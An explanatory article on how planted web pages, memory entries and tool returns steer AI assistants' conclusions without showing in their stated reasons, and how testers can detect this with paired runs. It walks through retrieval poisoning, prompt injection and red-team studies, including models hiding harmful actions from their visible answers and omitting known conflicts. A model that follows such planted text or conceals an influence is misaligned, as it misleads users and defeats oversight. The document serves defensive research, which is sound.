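# Planted context that steers a model's conclusions without appearing in its stated reasons, and how to detect it

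## What counts as steering without a trace

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything written so far and adding it. Companies have built assistants on such models that compare products, screen job applications and summarise mail. Much of what these assistants read comes from web pages, shared files, database records and notes saved from earlier conversations, rather than from the user or the developer. Anyone who can write to one of those places can put text in front of the model. Text that an outsider places where a model will read it while working is called *planted context*.

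*Covert steering* occurs when planted context changes a model's conclusion and the model's stated reasons omit that influence. The person who asked gets a recommendation with sensible reasons, perhaps with references, and no sign that an outsider influenced it.

### How text reaches a model

Apart from the developer's standing instructions, text reaches a model by four routes. The user types a message. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a program fetches documents relevant to the user's question, from the web or a company's own collection, and gives them to the model along with the question. A search engine, database or other tool that the model calls returns text, which is called the *tool return*. Many assistants also keep a memory of preferences and facts from past conversations, which the application adds to new conversations.

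The route by which text reaches an assistant does not establish who wrote it. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 real businesses to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. Buttons offering to summarize a web page opened the assistant with a prefilled message, part of which targeted its memory. The assistant could thus receive an advertiser's text as the user's message and store it as the user's preference. Microsoft did not measure how often these attempts changed a recommendation, or what reasons the assistants then gave.

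Before the model processes any of this material, the application joins it into one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers divide the sequence with role tags, which mark stretches of text as, for example, the user's message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The tags are meant to carry authority, so that text from a tool may inform the model but never command it. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and the model can weigh them against other signals, such as how a passage sounds. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which role a model assigns to each token. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, passages in the style of reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning at 85% under the correct tags, and at 85% again after the researchers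 relabelled the whole conversation as user text. The study examined internal activity and whether attacks succeed, but did not test whether the models' stated reasons disclosed the influence.

Older software avoids the problem by design. A database can take a query separately from its data, so it never executes the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no such division and only predicts the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness completely.

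Researchers have tried to add the division between instructions and data afterwards. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, marked external text so that the model could distinguish it from the user's text, and the share of successful attacks on GPT-family models fell from over 50% to under 2%. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotated the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Both groups measured resistance to attacks, not the reasons the models gave. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

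### A purchasing assistant with eight documents

Suppose a manufacturer needs 5,000 pressure valves and asks a purchasing assistant which of three suppliers to choose. The assistant retrieves eight documents. All details in this example are invented.

| Document | What it is | Content (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder's quotation | €41 per valve, delivery in 20 days |
| 2 | Birch's quotation | €36 per valve, delivery in 25 days |
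| 3 | Cedar's quotation | €43 per valve, delivery in 18 days |
| 4 | The buyer's own delivery records | Late deliveries last year: Alder 6%, Birch 4%, Cedar 9% |
| 5 | Certification register | All three hold the required certificate |
| 6 | Durability test in a trade magazine | Birch and Cedar level, Alder slightly behind |
| 7 | The buyer's purchasing policy | Price first, then reliability, then delivery time |
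| 8 | Web page styled as an independent buyer's guide | 7% of Birch valves fail within a year; Cedar is the better choice |

Someone working for Cedar wrote document 8 and put it where the assistant's search would find it. The 7% figure has no basis. With documents 1 to 7 alone, the assistant recommends Cedar in 10 runs out of 100 and Birch, the cheapest and most punctual, in nearly all the others. With document 8 added, it recommends Cedar in 70 (these figures are also invented for the example). A typical answer recommending Cedar cites documents 2, 3 and 6 to show that Cedar delivers a week sooner than Birch and that its valves did as well in the durability test. Every statement in the answer is correct, but it doesn't mention document 8, and the buyer pays €35,000 more than Birch would have charged.

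Microsoft illustrates its findings with a similar fictional case, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on an assistant's advice. The advice was biased by text planted in the assistant's memory weeks earlier, when the finance chief clicked a button they no longer remember clicking.

### The three layers of a rationale

A *rationale* is all the reasons a model states for its conclusion, and it has three layers. The *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before its answer. The explanation is the part of the answer that tells the user why. The citations link particular statements to particular documents. Many products hide the chain of thought from the user, and even a developer may get only a condensed version. Duzan and Stickland note this about Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence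 Settings* (2026).

An influence can appear in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted option instead of the correct one. Words pointing to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, in both the chain of thought and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The gap depends heavily on the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged it in 99.3% of its chains of thought and 79.9% of its answers.

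These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords, so a chance use of "source" or "pattern" could be counted as an acknowledgment, and a wrong answer that the model would have given anyway counts as hint-following if it happens to match the hint. The hints were also in the question, not in a planted document. These problems can't explain so large an imbalance, though, so someone who reads only the answers will miss a great deal that the chain of thought contains.

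*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on the document. The Cedar answer's reference to the durability test is correct, because document 6 reports the result. But the assistant already had the same result when it recommended Birch, so the test is not what made it switch to Cedar.

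Anyone who reports that a rationale is clean therefore has to state which layers they read. If the model plainly states in its chain of thought that document 8 was the deciding factor, the rationale as a whole has disclosed the influence, even though a buyer who sees only the explanation cannot know this.

### The three conditions

A case is covert steering when all of these hold:

1. An outsider planted the text.
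2. Without the text, the model would have reached a different conclusion.
3. The rationale contains no statement that the text influenced the conclusion.

Suppose Birch sends a notice that its price has risen to €45 (an invented figure), and the assistant switches to Alder. The notice rightly changed the conclusion, and nobody planted it. If the assistant didn't mention the new price, its explanation would be bad and a fair reason for complaint, but no outsider would have steered the conclusion.

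If the assistant reads document 8 and still recommends Birch as often as before, the attempted attack has failed. A planted page that praises Birch also makes no difference, even though the answer agrees with it, because the assistant would have picked Birch anyway.

A planted document can also steer an answer that openly cites it. Suppose the assistant recommends Cedar and writes that, according to the buyer's guide in document 8, 7% of Birch valves fail within a year. The advice is as bad as before, but the answer now includes the false claim and its source, so a careful reader can check them.

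Each condition has borderline cases, and for planting, one is advertising. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, the reporter Thomas Germain mentions a study of what ChatGPT cites when someone asks for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Such a post may be ordinary marketing for human readers, or it may have been written with the assistant in mind, and the text could be identical either way. An investigator may well establish that a document changed the conclusion, and that the stated reasons omit it, long before finding out who put it there and why.

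The requirement that the conclusion would have been different needs care because a model can give different answers to the same input. Write $C$ for everything in the model's context, $d$ for the planted text and $y$ for the conclusion it favours. The effect of the text is then a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(y \mid C) - P(y \mid C \setminus d)$$

In the purchasing example this is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 (invented figures). In 100 runs, about 10 of the 70 Cedar answers would have come without document 8, and the wording of the answers may not show which ones. If the document never turned a run away from Cedar, the chance that a given Cedar answer depended on it is 60 in 70, or about 86%. A verdict on a single answer is a probability of this kind. If an outsider has planted several pages with the same message, $d$ has to include all of them, because removing one may change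 nothing while the others remain.

A model can name a document without admitting that the document influenced its answer. For example, its chain of thought might list document 8 among its materials and then argue entirely from delivery times. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) count influence as disclosed only if the chain of thought shows an intent to fit the answer to the text. By that standard, all 15 models they tested disclosed less when a text arrived in a tool return than when the same words were in the user's message. The texts conveyed the user's own preferences through invented emails, notes and similar material, so this is evidence about disclosure and not about attacks. It is still a concern for defenders, because outsiders can put text in tool returns.

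### Instructions, evidence and passing remarks

Planted text that gives the model instructions its user did not give is *prompt injection*. In David C's example, a recruiting system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Security writers call this form indirect because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something it will later read.

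Document 8 contains a false claim rather than an order, and the assistant relies on it as it would on any other fact. Planting documents so that a RAG system fetches them and answers as the planter wants is called *retrieval poisoning*. Germain tested this with a false claim about himself. On a personal website with little traffic, he published an article about a fictitious hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the result. Germain didn't study the reasons behind the answers, but he reports that such tools sometimes link to the source, and an answer with that link is not covert. Nobody else had written about the contest, so the claim could hardly rest on other grounds, whereas in the purchasing example seven honest documents about valves supply respectable reasons for almost any choice.

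Text can change a model's conclusion without giving an order or false evidence. Duzan and Stickland asked models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and slipped in a remark that one airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices. Such remarks changed choices even though they had no bearing on the stated criteria. Because the remarks were in the prompt itself, the study tests what models leave out of their stated reasons, not planting. On a planted page, the equivalent would be a line saying that Cedar's founder grew up in the buyer's home town, which may be true.

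These differences determine which defences can help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes the aim of separating instructions from data, so that a model can read untrusted content for information without that content changing its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. This separation would not stop Document 8, because the document supplies information, and an assistant needs information from documents to compare suppliers.

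### Omission and ordered concealment

The purchasing assistant left document 8 out of its stated reasons without being told to. Such an omission doesn't require any intent to deceive. A model writes a chain of thought to reach an answer, and naming what influenced it may not help it do that. An attacker can also plant an instruction to hide the influence, which sounds harder to detect.

Duzan and Stickland found the reverse when they gave seven reasoning models the same detail either as a casual aside or as an order to act on it and conceal having done so. A second model monitoring the chain of thought caught 60% to 94% of the changed decisions under the order, because the order itself tended to appear in the reasoning. With the aside, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth. Because the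 order also told the models to act on the detail, the comparison cannot show how much the demand for secrecy contributes by itself.

Models sometimes follow planted instructions to conceal an action from the visible answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. The planted text had to bring about a harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and leave no sign of it in the final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. In seven of the 41 scenarios the judges scored only the action, so a success there is not evidence of concealment.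 In the other 34 they also scored the visible answer, but not the chain of thought, which the organisers had switched off for ten of the 13 models.

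## How planted text reaches a model and changes its conclusion

An investigation of a suspect answer starts with a list of the places the system reads from, including saved memories, and the people who can write to each of them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, rank attackers by this access. The weakest publish web pages and hope that a search finds them. Stronger ones edit a page that searches already return often, such as a forum thread, or control a slot in the list of results. The strongest control the search service or another tool. Of the 34 studies in the review, 23 cover attackers who publish pages, three cover edits to existing pages, two cover control of result slots, and none covers control of tools. The low counts reflect a lack of research and are not evidence that tools are safe.

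### Document collections

The first place to inspect in a RAG system is the document collection, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes as particularly exposed. If the collection draws on Wikipedia, anyone can add text to it by editing an article, and an insider can add a file to a company's private collection.

A program called the retriever chooses what the model reads. It turns the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar things, and passes on the few texts closest to the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives from this two conditions that a planted text must meet. The *retrieval condition* is that the retriever passes on the text for that question. The *generation condition* is that the model gives the planter's answer after reading it.

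The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high, but it would not lead the model to any particular answer. Document 8 in the purchasing example meets both conditions, because it is about valve suppliers and gives a reason to reject Birch. A text can meet the generation condition without offering evidence, since a passing remark can also change the model's choice.

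When Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in collections of millions, models gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The rate was 97% on one set of questions, even though the collection held 2,681,468 honest texts and the simulated attacker had no access to the retriever. A large collection gives little protection because the retriever passes the model only a handful of texts, and the five planted ones can make up most of them. The experiments date from the time of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and they scored only the answers, not the reasons behind them.

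If the model never reaches the planted conclusion on its own, the two conditions multiply:

$$P(\text{adopted}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

An investigator can read the first factor from the system's retrieval logs without judging the model, and can rule out any text that never reached it. Whether the remaining texts changed the answer depends on the second factor, which later studies have found to be high even for a single text.

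### Web research agents

A *deep research agent* splits a question into parts, runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. It rewrites its search queries as it goes, so an attacker cannot know exactly which query a planted page has to match. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested how such agents respond to false documents that contain no instructions.

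The MisKnow-Agent framework used a language model to invent one specific false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark. For a chemistry task, the conclusion was that a simulation program had gained a new feature that improved its accuracy by an invented amount. The model then wrote supporting documents in the style of research papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts. These documents appeared to come from institutions of high, medium or low authority. Five models with web search checked every document, and only those that all five classified as misleading stayed in the set. The researchers also screened the documents by hand, which left 5,933, and checked each false conclusion against authoritative sources.

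The researchers tested two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They inserted the false documents among real search results and published nothing on the web. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, so a mention or a refutation did not count. A judge model classified the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

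Without the false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one false document, an average of 54.7% did across the six combinations of framework and model. The table gives the averages for each factor that the researchers varied. In every row except the first, the agents could encounter up to three false documents.

| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
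|---|---|
| Number of documents | none 0%, one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |
| Place in the search results | top 66.2%, spread by relevance 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| Time of arrival | first search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Apparent authority of the source | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |

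Rank made almost no difference once a document was in the list, so an investigator cannot rule out a page because it was listed last. Timing mattered far more. When a false document arrived with the first search, the agent went on reading and could still find something that contradicted or displaced it, but no later search could do this for a document that arrived with the last one. The pages an agent read shortly before it began to write are therefore a good place to start.

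A document's style made more difference than the authority of its supposed publisher. The gap between documents styled as papers and those styled as posts was 23.5 points, compared with 14.8 between high-authority and low-authority publishers. Style is a poor signal for an agent to rely on because anyone can copy the layout of a research paper.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the two factors of the equation separately. WebThinker running on Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those. Running on Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51.0% of those. The overall rates are similar, at 55% and 50%, so comparing them alone could hide the fact that the Intern-S1-Pro system found a false document less often but was more likely to adopt its conclusion when it did.

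All three models that ran the agents were also among the five checkers. As checkers, they classified every document in the set as misleading, but they often repeated those documents' conclusions when writing reports. A vendor's evidence that its model can recognise false documents therefore doesn't establish that the model will reject them while doing other work.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where adoption without any defence ranged from 60% to 76% depending on the model. The first added an instruction to the user's question to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, which reduced adoption to between 37% and 57%. The second used another agent to check the finished report claim by claim and correct it, which reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, adoption ranged from 15% to 62%. The 62% was for Intern-S1-Pro,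 which did worse with both defences than with either one alone. They think this is probably because the checking agent searched the same contaminated results and accepted the false document when it found it again.

Google's Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable. The researchers could not alter its web search, so they supplied the planted documents as local files and left online search on. With one document, 27% of reports adopted the planted content, and with three, 54% did. When the three documents came from low-authority sources, only 8% did. A local file may influence the model differently than a page found on the web, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others.

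The study judged the final reports' conclusions but did not systematically examine their stated reasons, so its 54.7% figure mixes open and covert steering in unknown proportions. The false conclusions were so specific that a report could hardly adopt one without repeating planted material, which a suspicious reader could look up. A preference for Cedar over Birch gives the reader no such specific claim to check.

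### Pages that anyone can edit

An attacker can add a comment to a popular page instead of trying to get a new page into the search results, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov showed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026). They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

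The researchers then intercepted the search results, without changing the live web, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page per topic. The altered snippet reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name, which is 22% to 37% of all reports. The agents cited the altered page in 60% to 100% of the runs that received the snippet. The paper's detailed results list the 38% to 51% as the rate of mentions in those runs, but its abstract calls it a citation rate, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description.

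Diluting the planted text weakened its effect only a little. When the researchers put a longer passage at the end of a complete Reddit thread, the passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved words, but 30% to 53% of the reports that could have picked up the name still included it. The subject mattered more. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the exposed reports, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

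All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false content, but they did count the citations in those agents' reports. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and three of 748 from OpenAI's agent. The low figure for OpenAI's agent is weak evidence that it avoids such pages, since an agent can read a page without citing it.

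Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports named a compound that does not exist. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that they were already facing attempts at this kind of attack.

This study counted visible citations and mentions in the reports and did not examine the reasoning. Much of the steering it found leaves a trace. For example, Co-STORM recommended an invented restaurant near Austin and cited the Reddit thread where the researchers had simulated a planted comment. A reader can follow such a link, but it leads to a discussion with many contributors, and the report does not identify which comment led to the recommendation.

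Thomas Germain's hot-dog article of February 2026 did not even need a popular page, because no other page covered the contest.

### Invented support and invented criteria

In March 2026, a television programme on consumer protection ran a commercial version of that experiment. It planted reviews, rankings and testimonials online for a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9, and several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. In September 2026, Bi, Wang and colleagues described the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and tested what such layers of apparent support add to a bare claim.

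The benchmark contains 72,039 real web pages, plus 770 planted pages about invented brands at each of three levels. The claim about a brand stays the same across levels. At the first level, a page simply states the claim, often written as a personal post. At the second, the claim appears inside a natural-looking guide or ranking. At the third, it comes with certificates, test reports, ratings and user feedback that seem to confirm it. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions at each level. An agent counted as fooled if its final answer described an invented brand favorably, even just as worth considering. The rates cover only runs in which the agent could see a planted page about the brand.

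Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 29.7% of those runs at the first level, 38.6% at the second and 51.6% at the third. Other agents did not follow this pattern. Kimi-K3, for example, stayed between 32% and 38% at all three levels. The agents' average score for recognising that the evidence was unreliable fell more clearly, from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third, on a scale from 0 to 2.

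A prompt that warned the agents about poisoned pages helped some of them a great deal. Kimi-K3's rate fell to between 11% and 24%, while GPT-5.6-sol's hardly changed. With the warning, agents looked up independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs, compared with 2% without it. They did this equally often at all three levels, yet endorsements still rose from 28.6% at the first level to 38.6% at the third, so more checking did not reliably lead to a better answer. Letting the model reason before answering lowered endorsements by 9 to 20 points in the two models where the researchers tried it.

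Bi and colleagues came closer to examining the rationale than the other studies of web agents. A judge model read each agent's visible messages and final answer, and scored whether the agent had recognised the unreliable evidence and whether it had withdrawn a claim it had earlier accepted. The judge did not score whether a recommendation named the planted page as its reason. GPT-5.6-sol's transcripts contained only tool calls and final answers, so the judge could not score withdrawal for that model. For Claude Opus 4.8 under the standard prompt, only one run contained a visible message in which the agent adopted the invented brand before its final answer, although the agent endorsed such brands in 30% to 52% of runs. A transcript can therefore go from an ordinary search to a bad recommendation without showing the agent being persuaded.

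Luo and colleagues found that planted praise for a product almost never changed the agents' choice in one experiment. They built a closed collection of web pages covering 20 categories of invented products, with a clear best choice in each. Three research agents always found the best product when no pages were planted. The researchers then planted three pages that promoted the third-best product as the best overall. The agents chose it in none of the runs when honest pages were plentiful and in 6% when they were scarce. When the researchers added an instruction to the AI, the rates were 5% and 1%, respectively.

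The result changed when the planted pages introduced an invented measure of quality on which the third-best product led. The agents chose that product in 16% of runs when honest pages were plentiful and in 28% when they were scarce. The honest pages contradicted the claim that the product was best, but none discussed the new measure.

This may explain part of the difference between the studies, although they also used different models and definitions of success. The brands that Bi and colleagues planted did not exist, and some of Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions also described things that did not exist. Honest sources rarely deny such things. But authoritative evidence directly contradicted Zhu and colleagues' other conclusions, so a lack of contradiction may not be the whole explanation. In the purchasing example, no other document gives a failure rate for Birch valves, so nothing the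 assistant reads contradicts the planted figure. An investigator should therefore look hardest at any claim the agent read that matters to its conclusion and comes from only one source or one cluster of related sources.

At least 96% of the reports in this experiment named the invented measure. A reader would see it as one more reason for the choice, and nothing would indicate that someone had made it up. Mentioning the measure also doesn't prove that it influenced the choice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but placed the promoted product in its top two in only 7.5% of runs. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode, so there was no separate chain of thought to compare with the reports.

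### Tool returns

A model usually has no second source to check a tool's output against. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues altered the returns of three tools and recorded how often 14 models carried the error into their final answers. They changed the returns directly, so the experiment corresponds to an outsider who controls the tool or the data behind it, which is more control than the owner of one web page has.

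| Tool and task | Alteration | Share of answers with the error | Same share, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, factual questions | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent, summaries of papers and novels | One false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor, arithmetic | A result off by a factor of up to two, sometimes with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

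A sub-agent is a second model that does part of the work for the main model. In this test, it returned a five-sentence summary without the source text, so the main model could not check its claims against the original.

The last column matters most for steering because it covers errors on questions the model could answer correctly without the tool, so ignorance cannot explain them. Even when search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the models repeated it in 12.6% of cases. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, also adopted plausible wrong answers in the search test about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had been right without the tool.

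The channel through which text reached the model mattered a lot for code results, but much less for search results and summaries. Six models adopted wrong arithmetic results in 40.2% of cases when the results came from the code executor, compared with 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user and 3.8% when they appeared under a heading for background material. The conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool, so the text's label may not fully explain the difference. If a model rejects a suspicious tool return that an investigator pastes into a chat window, it may still accept the same text in normal use.

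Yang and colleagues examined the stated reasons and found that, in search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers containing the error warned the user of a problem. One model, Muse Glimmer, accounted for most of the warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%. The models often noted a problem in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Two Qwen models, whose full chains of thought were available, mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the code tasks where they went on to adopt the wrong result, and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73% of those tasks. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning on search tasks, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

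For two GPT models the share was between 4% and 15%. OpenAI supplies only summaries of their reasoning, so it is unclear from these figures whether the models overlooked the conflict or the summaries left it out. The Qwen results show most clearly why it matters which part of a model's rationale someone reads. The user of such a system gets a wrong number stated confidently, while the developer has a record of the model working out the right one.

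Instructing the models to check or report conflicts reduced adoption modestly. Telling six models to verify conflicting tool results by making more tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked properly. Telling them to report conflicts and explain the basis of their answers lowered adoption less, to 72.0% for search and 38.6% for code.

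### Honest documents that are out of date

A document can mislead a model even if nobody planted it. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. They asked a model about each case without a document. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with a document stating the old guidance, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

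Without an instruction to trust the document, this happened in 30% of cases for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Many RAG systems include a similar instruction to keep the model close to its sources, but it also gives any bad source more influence. Subject knowledge offered little protection. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document.

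The models could use dates when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying. In a further test on 50 of the reversals, this information made the largest Qwen model switch to the current answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, with the old document unchanged, had little effect. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. But an outsider can put any date on a page, and wrong dates could make the ranking favour outdated documents.

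Outdated documents fail the first condition for covert steering, because no outsider planted them to influence the answer. Investigators still need to rule them out as an innocent explanation before anyone alleges an attack. They also have none of the features of malicious text, so a filter that looks for those features will let them through. The same filter will let through an old page that an outsider deliberately recirculates.

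Ahmed and colleagues mainly scored whether the answers were current or outdated, and did not measure how often the models acknowledged the document's influence in their stated reasons. They report that models sometimes identified a document as superseded or uncertain and followed it anyway, much as the Qwen models did with wrong arithmetic. So when a model expresses doubt about a source in its reasoning, that is not evidence that the source left its answer unchanged.

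## Testing whether a source moves the conclusion

Before releasing an assistant, a company can measure how far planted text would move its conclusions. The tester writes a text that favours one answer, runs the same task many times with the text and many times without it, and compares how often each conclusion appears. Two conditions, or arms, that differ in only one piece of context form a *paired run*. In the purchasing example, one arm has documents 1 to 7 and the other has documents 1 to 8. The tester does not rely on the model's stated reasons, so the comparison works even if they are worthless.

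This kind of test covers only the texts the tester thought of. It also shows only whether the conclusion moved. How often the model mentions the influence in its stated reasons has to be measured separately.

### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Everything except the text has to stay the same, including the model version, the developer's instructions, the wording of the question and the order of the other documents. Each run should start a new conversation. If the assistant searches the web, the tester has to save one set of results and replay it, because live results change from day to day.

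The wording of a request can change a model's conclusion even when the source stays the same. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5-mini to rate papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The model gave 8 out of 10 to 50% of the submissions when the request included other papers as a standard for each rating, to 66% without those papers, and to only 7% when the request called for a harsh reviewer. If a tester changes the request and the source together, it is hard to tell how much the source affected the result.

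A test should present the text to the model the way it would arrive in real use, because the route can change the size and even the direction of the effect. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models the same passages either in a user message or as a tool return. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, accounts of things going wrong raised the probability of a cautious choice by 42 percentage points in a user message and by 10 in a tool return. For Mistral Small 3.2, they raised it by 24 points in a user message and lowered it by 14 in a tool return.

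Models can also favour an option because of its position or label. The usual remedy is to present the options in every order equally often and average the results. Zheng and colleagues used both orders and six formats, which differed in how they labelled the options and where they told the model to answer with only a label. The same negative passages had an average effect on five models of 8 to 24 points, depending on the format.

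A comparison with no text at all has a further weakness. Any added page makes the prompt longer and draws attention to a subject, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with what the page argues. The tester therefore needs a second control, a neutral text on the same topic with similar length and style. For document 8, this could be a page in the style of a buyer's guide that explains how to maintain valves. Write $p_{\text{text}}$, $p_{\text{neutral}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ for the share of runs that reach the favoured conclusion in each arm. The total effect then splits into two parts:

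$$p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{neutral}}) + (p_{\text{neutral}} - p_{\text{none}})$$

Part of a source's effect on a conclusion comes from its argument, and part comes from bringing up the topic. In Zheng and colleagues' questions about working arrangements, opinions in favour of remote work raised the models' preference for it by 20 points compared with no text. Neutral passages about workplaces raised it by about 8 points, which leaves 12 for the opinions. Because there were only five such questions, the margin of error on those 12 points was wide enough to include zero.

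It also helps to include a text that argues for the opposite answer. If an assistant already recommends Cedar in 95% of runs, a page in Cedar's favour can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, so the assistant will look robust even if a page against Cedar would change its recommendation.

### Random variation and the number of runs

Because answers vary from run to run, two sets of runs without the planted text will differ a little. Comparing them shows how much movement to expect from chance alone. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a version of this check that measures how well eight ratings of the same paper agree.

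Testers sometimes set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero. This makes runs more repeatable but hides how much the source changes the probability of an answer. If the model answers with a single label, a rise in Cedar's probability from 10% to 45% leaves the output unchanged at temperature zero, while a rise from 45% to 55% looks like a complete reversal. For single-label answers, a tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can read them instead, as Zheng and colleagues did for three of their four sets of tasks. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability depends on which reasoning it writes, so the tester has to estimate it from repeated runs.

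How many runs are enough depends on the smallest shift worth finding. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that reach the conclusion without the text, $p_2$ the share with it, and $\bar p$ the average of the two. A standard formula for the number of independent runs in each arm is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so a text with no effect will produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the stated size.

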